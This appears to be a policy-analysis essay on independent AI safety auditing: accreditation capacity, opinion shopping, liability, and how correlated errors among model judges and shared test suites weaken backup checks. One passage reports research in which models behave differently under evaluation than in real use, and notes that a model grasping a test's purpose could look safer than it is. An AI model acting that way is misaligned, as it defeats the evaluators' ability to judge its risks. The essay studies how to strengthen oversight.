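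The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect opt-in fees from industry and assign auditors to developers. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies, so Congress should have agencies oversee private auditors rather than do all the technical work themselves. The fees would resemble the common fund that other researchers have proposed, but a developer that didn't opt in would presumably owe nothing.

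Federal law could also displace the state schemes. A bill introduced in June would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

The White House Accord will take effect before any of these. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on December 3 to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026 (White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. Stan points out that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

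The published commitments name no audit firms. METR and Accenture already work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has four embedded assessors, but the commitments do not specify whether such arrangements count. If they do, a company could meet the deadline without adding any scrutiny.

Audit firms have criticised the accord for the same vagueness. Avani Desai heads Schellman, which audits companies' security and sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and a firm might help design a developer's controls and then assess them. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN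 adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both firms would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, since a strict entry standard keeps out cheaper competitors and perhaps small non-profits. Their complaint still seems right, because an accord that required only "an external auditor" would accept almost anyone. Desai also concedes that experience of auditing governance and internal controls does not by itself qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system, a concession that does little to help the audit business.

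### What fifty new auditors would add

The argument that accreditation can stretch testing capacity rests on three premises: capable firms exist, accreditation would attract them, and their work can substitute for that of specialists.

Suppose accreditation brings 50 new auditors into the invented budget, and 10 of the 100 present evaluators stop testing to train and inspect them. That leaves 90 evaluators and 50 newcomers:

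140 × 18 weeks = 2,520 person-weeks

2,520 ÷ 24 = 105 deep tests, or 66% of the 160 model-risk pairs

The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as able as the evaluators they join. The table shows the results if they are less able, or if they aren't really new. As before, each pair has a 6% chance of a hidden danger, and a specialist's test catches 80% of dangers.

| The 50 newcomers | Deep tests a year | Coverage | Dangers found |
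|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 47% | 3.6 |
| As able as present evaluators | 105 | 66% | 5.0 |
| Tests catch only 50% of dangers | 105 | 66% | 4.4 |
| 20 of them hired from present evaluators | 90 | 56% | 4.3 |
| Do only compliance audits | 67 | 42% | 3.2 |

Mediocre newcomers would still help, provided their tests supplemented the specialists'. The newcomers' tests would need to catch only 16% of dangers to make up for the 10 evaluators who stopped testing. But coverage is 66% whether they catch 80% or 16%, so a regulator who tracked only coverage wouldn't notice the difference.

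### Whether able firms exist

Some commercial firms can already test models. Irregular and SpecterOps do hacking work for developers and governments, and Scale has built a chemistry test. Far fewer can test for deception or loss of control. METR has trouble finding people with these skills even at $503,000 a year, and accreditation won't increase their number. If commercial firms offered more, they might hire staff away from METR and AISI, as in the fourth row of the table.

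Brundage and colleagues suggest academic researchers and graduate students as a larger source. Many have the technical skills, and some would welcome the income and experience. Part-time students might be good at running and interpreting tests but less able to stand up to a developer's lawyers over a disputed finding. Students who hope to work for a developer also have a reason to please it.

Training new auditors also reduces testing at first, as it would with trainees hired by a common fund. Training 50 auditors at the same rate and rechecking a fifth of their tests would take about 300 of the 10 reassigned evaluators' 450 working weeks. But if the new auditors do no tests while they train, the field does only 67 tests in the first year.

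Accreditors also have few good standards to judge auditors against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An examination can show that an auditor knows the standard methods, but not that those methods would find a danger in next year's models. Brundage and colleagues warn that formal standards usually take years to update, while AI abilities change within months.

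### Whether accreditation would draw firms in

Firms enter a market because they expect customers. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop in Paris, acknowledges that the market for independent AI assurance does not yet exist at scale. Panellists blamed weak demand from industry and investors' reluctance to back an unproven business. The admission is more persuasive because Fathom has a stake in the idea's success. Laws like the one in Illinois address the weak demand by creating customers.

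Commercial audits may not pay for enough auditors. At $350,000 each, 50 auditors cost $17.5 million a year. If the six companies in the accord each bought an AAL-1 audit at the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate, they would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million, enough to pay 5 to 10 auditors for a year. Supporting all 50 would take about $2.9 million per company per year, which is closer to the price of AAL-3, the level that Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult to reach.

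Auditors could spread their costs over customers other than frontier developers. Desai mentions a joint offering from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, an AI insurance company, that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Many more companies use AI agents than train frontier models, so this market could support a large profession. An auditor who checks customer-service agents would still need substantial training before testing an unreleased model for sabotage.

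If lawmakers want audits only of the few frontier laboratories, a government could do the work itself, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests. A commercial auditing profession makes more sense if lawmakers want audits of hundreds of companies.

### Whether their work can stand in for specialists'

Most of the laws and bills call for compliance audits, which do not replace deep tests. If accreditation produced 50 compliance auditors and took 10 evaluators away from testing, coverage would fall to 42%.

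Commercial auditors could still free specialists from work that doesn't need them. At the budget's rate of about $19,000 per person-week, an AAL-1 audit costs as much as 15 to 31 person-weeks of work. Doing these audits for six companies would take specialists 93 to 185 person-weeks, as much time as four to eight deep tests. An accounting firm is probably better at parts of this work, such as checking whether the person who signed off a release had the authority to stop it. An auditor could also check that a developer gave its testers the access and time it had promised, since the testers may be reluctant to complain if it didn't.

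Commercial auditors can do harm if developers hire them in place of specialists. Suppose that commercial auditors' tests catch 50% of dangers, and that developers respond to their arrival by refusing access for a third of the specialists' tests. The specialists then do 45 tests and the commercial auditors 37 or 38. Coverage rises from 47% to 52%, but the number of dangers found falls from 3.6 to 3.3 a year. Specialty endorsements would help if a law allowed only auditors endorsed in biosecurity to test for biological risks.

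### When accreditation is the bottleneck

Europe's experience with medical devices shows how a stricter approval system can reduce capacity. Manufacturers of most devices that carry some risk, from contact lenses to pacemakers, must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private firm approved by a national authority. After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU adopted a tougher regulation in 2017 that required every notified body to apply for approval again and manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale.

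Notified bodies could apply from November 2017, and the first won approval in January 2019. The new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. When the European Commission proposed more time in January 2023, it counted 36 approved bodies. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. About 22,800 certificates issued under the old rules were due to lapse by May 2024, some 17,000 of them in the five months before that deadline. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

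In March 2023, the EU amended the law to extend the deadlines, on certain conditions, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The notified bodies caused only part of the delay, because many manufacturers applied late or with incomplete files. But the regulation had cut the supply of assessors while increasing the work for each.

New York's bill has a similar weakness. The accreditation rules are due by July 2028, and from January 2029 developers may use only accredited verifiers. The first European body took 14 months to win approval after applications opened. At that pace, New York's first accredited verifier would appear in September 2029, eight months after developers needed one. In those eight months, developers could not comply and could be fined up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations.

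The consequences would be worse if a scheme covered deep tests as well as compliance reports, because current evaluators would also need accreditation. At least 100 of the 140 people in the budget (71%) would have to be accredited to match the 75 tests the field did before. If only half were accredited in the first year, they could do 52 tests, and coverage would fall to 33%.

The EU's remedy of extending old certificates would also work less well for AI. The EU could extend a pacemaker's certificate because an assessor had approved the same device years earlier. A frontier model released in 2029 would have no certificate to extend, so a regulator without enough auditors would have to delay the release or allow it without an audit.

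Lawmakers could avoid much of this by giving experienced evaluators provisional accreditation and inspecting their work afterwards. They could also start the accredited-only rule once a set number of auditors had qualified, instead of on a fixed date. Either change would let some weak auditors in for a while, but that is probably the smaller risk given how few strong ones there are.

### Opinion shopping

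Fathom expects competition between verifiers to drive a "race to the top" in the quality of evaluations. Weil's objection applies here too, because competition rewards leniency when developers choose their own auditors. A developer can look for the auditor most likely to approve, a practice known as opinion shopping.

Suppose three accredited auditors each have a 30% chance of passing a developer that should fail, and that their errors are independent. If the developer can sound out all three before signing a contract, it has a 66% chance of finding one that would pass it. If a clearinghouse assigns the auditor, the chance stays at 30%. Real auditors would often make the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but sounding out more auditors never lowers the developer's chance of passing.

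The bans in Illinois and New York on paying for a particular result don't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, because the developer makes that choice before paying anyone. Having a clearinghouse assign auditors prevents this. A weaker alternative is to adapt the US securities rule that requires listed companies to disclose when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the previous one. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that replaced its auditor after a critical draft would have to explain the change publicly.

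Rules about auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit could also be tighter. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. New York's bill would let the state office impose a waiting period but would not require one.

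Auditors also have reputations to protect, and the Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But that risk didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving them, and Congress created the PCAOB in response. In a small field, regulators might also hesitate to shut down a bad firm. If the budget's 50 newcomers worked for two firms of equal size, withdrawing accreditation from one would remove about 19 tests, or 12 percentage points of coverage.

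### Liability and safe harbours

A developer might sue an auditor over a critical report that hurt its share price, and victims of an attack might sue over a favourable one. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less money than developers and may sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest models, which most need independent review.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a court would make the auditor pay a tenth. The auditor's expected loss would be $100,000, about a fifth of the $467,000 fee budgeted for a deep test. If the chance were 1 in 200, the expected loss would be $500,000, more than the fee.

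Audit reports also create legal risks for developers. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, cautions that a report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in litigation, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A developer that follows this advice may try to keep candid findings out of writing. Penalties in Illinois are too small to strongly discourage this. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

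A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet set conditions, and one that required audits would reward developers for getting them. An early version of SB 813 would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when the harm occurred. A victim could still have won by proving carelessness despite that presumption. The summary of the final law does not mention the presumption, though Fathom's workshop still listed protection from lawsuits among the possible incentives.

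Such protection would probably attract more customers than a trust mark would, but it would also make lenient auditors much more valuable to developers, which would encourage opinion shopping. The Institute for Security and Technology prefers to keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. A narrower version might work if it covered only the risks and model version the auditor examined. For example, a developer whose model was tested for hacking risks could not use the certificate to defend against claims from victims of a biological attack, or against claims arising after a major update to the model.

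A safe harbour for testers would do more for capacity. It could protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts when they probe a model in ways that its terms of service forbid. Brundage and colleagues would require testers to disclose responsibly and not misuse sensitive material, and would ensure that at least one of the developer and the auditor is liable for any harm within the audit's scope. Developers could offer much of this by contract now, by publishing permission to test, providing a channel for reporting problems and promising not to retaliate.

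## Errors that repeat across combined strategies

Reuse and automation combine well because they shorten different parts of a test. In the invented budget, using each test on five models cuts building from 10 person-weeks per model to 2, and automation cuts running and reading from 10 to 4. The report still takes 4, so a deep test needs 10 person-weeks instead of 24:

1,800 ÷ 10 = 180 tests

The year has only 160 model-risk pairs, so in theory all of them can be tested, with 200 person-weeks left over. That is enough for eight deep tests done entirely by hand. If the combined tests still catch 80% of dangers, they find 7.7 of the year's 9.6, while 75 separate tests would find 3.6.

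Even if the combined tests were much worse than the old ones at catching problems, they would still find more in total as long as their catch rate stayed above 37.5%. But published coverage would be 100% whatever the catch rate, and evaluators would learn the actual rate only if another check caught what these tests missed.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose a model can break into a company network if it has two days to work, but not if it has two hours. The light screen that picks models for the eight manual tests limits how long the model may run, and so does the shared suite. The model judge reads transcripts of unfinished attacks and correctly scores them as failures. The model passes all three checks because it never had enough time to finish an attack.

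Two checks that each miss 20% of dangers together miss 4% if their errors are independent (0.2 × 0.2). If they fail on the same cases, they together miss 20%, and one of them is useless. For anything in between, when both checks have the same miss rate:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the miss rate and r is the correlation between the two checks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

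This formula applies to checks that back each other up. The stages of a single automated test form a chain instead, because the suite has to draw out a danger before the judge can recognise it. If each stage fails 20% of the time, the test catches 64% of dangers when the failures are independent and 80% when they fall on the same cases, so overlap within the chain does no harm. Overlap is harmful when a partner institute or an accredited auditor repeats the test to catch its mistakes but makes the same ones.

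A shared suite can also repeat one mistake across many models. Suppose five of the year's models gain the same dangerous ability, and five teams each test one of them. If the teams use their own tests and each independently has a 20% chance of missing the ability, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all use one suite that has a 20% chance of being unable to detect the ability, the chance that all five miss it is 20%.

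### How alike the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

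Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, with each judge's answers serving as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Underrating is more worrying for safety tests, since an unreleased model may well be more capable than any judge the evaluators can use.

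Leaving out the tested developer's own judge doesn't fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked the answers of 39 models and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

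These two studies measure whether models give the same answers. For backup checks, the more useful measure is how often judges are wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the majority view of 100 people per pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about two independent judges:

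9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02%. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Panels of people also share errors, though Kohli estimates that they provide about twice as much independent information.

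Most of those judges are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer ones which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a set of safety-related answers, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

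The most recent pair of models in this research may be the most alike. *FinGREAT* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on classifying 483 financial passages and found them equally accurate. Of the 43 passages that at least one model got wrong, both got 27 wrong, so each model made 35 errors. If their errors were independent, they would have overlapped on about 2.5 passages. The correlation between their errors is about 0.75, although some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous passages.

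The table applies these correlations to two checks that each miss 20% of dangers.

| Correlation between errors | Where it comes from | Dangers both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 4% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 7% |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 10% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 13% |
| 0.75 | Two frontier models (*FinGREAT*) | 16% |
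| 1 | Identical errors | 20% |

None of these studies measured how often evaluators miss dangerous abilities, and Hossain and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to very different judges or tasks, so the table is a rough guide to how much a backup check might help.

Other evidence suggests that models often make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Pali, an ancient Buddhist language, and found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of them, only one model made a major error, and in none did all four. But the auditors judged fewer than half of the 600 translations of those passages, so they may have missed some shared errors. Even in *FinGREAT*, all 44 models failed on only two passages.

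### Separate teams with the same instructions

Separate teams writing the same program can make the same mistakes, though software engineers have long hoped otherwise. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-launch program from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

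In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Over a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Safety evaluators face the same problem if several teams work from one definition of, say, "meaningful help with a biological weapon". Even if each team wrote its own tasks and ran them carefully, they could all leave out the same step.

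Backups that share some errors are still useful. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

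Extra judges can't correct an error that starts with the tested model. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results a long way in opposite directions. If a model misreads the purpose of a shared suite, every judge scores the same distorted behaviour. Here the error made models look less safe than they were, but a model that worked out the purpose might look safer.

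### Combinations that help and combinations that hurt

Automation frees experts to do manual testing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) divides audit tasks into those for AI, those for people with AI assistance and those reserved for people, because automation widens coverage but is poor at judging context. In the budget, the eight manual tests would be the work reserved for people. If evaluators chose all eight based on the light screen's results, they could miss the same problems the screen missed, so they should pick some of the tests at random.

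Continuous review also supports automation, because evaluators inside a company can compare an automated judge's findings with the developer's own logs and ask staff what an odd phrase means, as METR's investigators had to do with "PHASEONE". A common fund could pay for a second test suite, which a single evaluator has little reason to build when a free one exists.

Accreditation and a shared public suite work badly together. With the 50 newcomers from the accreditation example, the field would have 2,520 person-weeks, enough for 252 combined tests. That is 92 more than the number of pairs, so evaluators could repeat 92 earlier tests. They would find about 0.9 more dangers a year if the repeats had independent errors, and about 0.5 at Kohli's correlation of 0.39. If the newcomers ran the same suite with the same judge, they would find almost none, yet the public would see 92 additional audits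 by accredited firms. An accreditation exam on standard methods would make newcomers more likely to test this way.

Mutual recognition between governments also removes a chance to catch mistakes, although that chance is small anyway if both institutes use the same test suite.

A flaw in the suite can also make triage fail. Suppose a developer decides whether a new model needs an outside test by running light benchmarks built from the suite's public tasks. If the older reference model saw those tasks in training, its score is too high. A new model that is much better at hacking could then score no higher, and the developer could skip the outside test.

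### Keeping errors apart

It is unclear how much evaluators gain by choosing judges from different companies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among frontier judges.

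Mixing strong and weak judges seems to work better, though not on every kind of question. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On general questions, the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI voted more accurately on their own than the mixed panel did (93.3% to 91.5%), but the mixed panel did better on safety questions (71.3% to 68.0%). *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests also checking with encoders, models that classify text without generating any, because their errors follow a different pattern from those of chatbot-style models.

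Evaluators can look for shared mistakes by labelling about 100 examples by hand, but a low correlation doesn't prove that the judges are independent. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a group of judges shared a weakness. As the researchers added more cases that exposed it, the correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, while their majority decisions got worse.

Adding 3 person-weeks of new, unpublished tasks to each combined test means each test takes 13 person-weeks, so evaluators could do 138 tests and cover 86% of pairs. Suppose a gap in the shared suite would halve the suite's catch rate to 40%, and the private tasks would raise it to 60%.

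| Arrangement | Coverage | Dangers found if the suite is sound | Dangers found if it has the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suite only | 100% | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Shared suite and private tasks | 86% | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Private tasks reduce findings by about one a year when the suite is sound and add about one when it isn't. On these figures, they are worth adding if evaluators think a gap is about as likely as not. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent where feasible and protected against gaming, and a suite with public and private parts is one way to do both.

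The people or models that check a test should not be the ones that wrote it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that AI-written tests caught far fewer faults when the model wrote them after seeing faulty code. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), AI agents built practice environments out of ordinary software. A different model found on average 2.1 more problems per environment than the original model found in its own work. Most of the extra problems were minor, and both models caught the critical ones.

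People and models also notice different things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a biology task whose official solution left out two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models in the study noticed this, but the human experts did not. Separate teams should also write their own definitions of the danger, because programmers who shared a specification made some of the same mistakes.

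Eight random manual tests a year would reveal little about how well the combined tests work. The manual tests would find a missed danger about once every 13 years if the combined tests caught 80% of dangers, and about once every four years if they caught only 40%.

Evaluators could learn faster by running the combined test on models that a manual test has already shown to be dangerous. Of eight such models, it should catch about six at an 80% catch rate and about three at 40%. Testing all eight would take 80 of the 200 spare person-weeks and leave enough for five new manual tests. The eight models would have only the kinds of danger someone already knew how to find, so evaluators should use the five manual tests to try unfamiliar methods.
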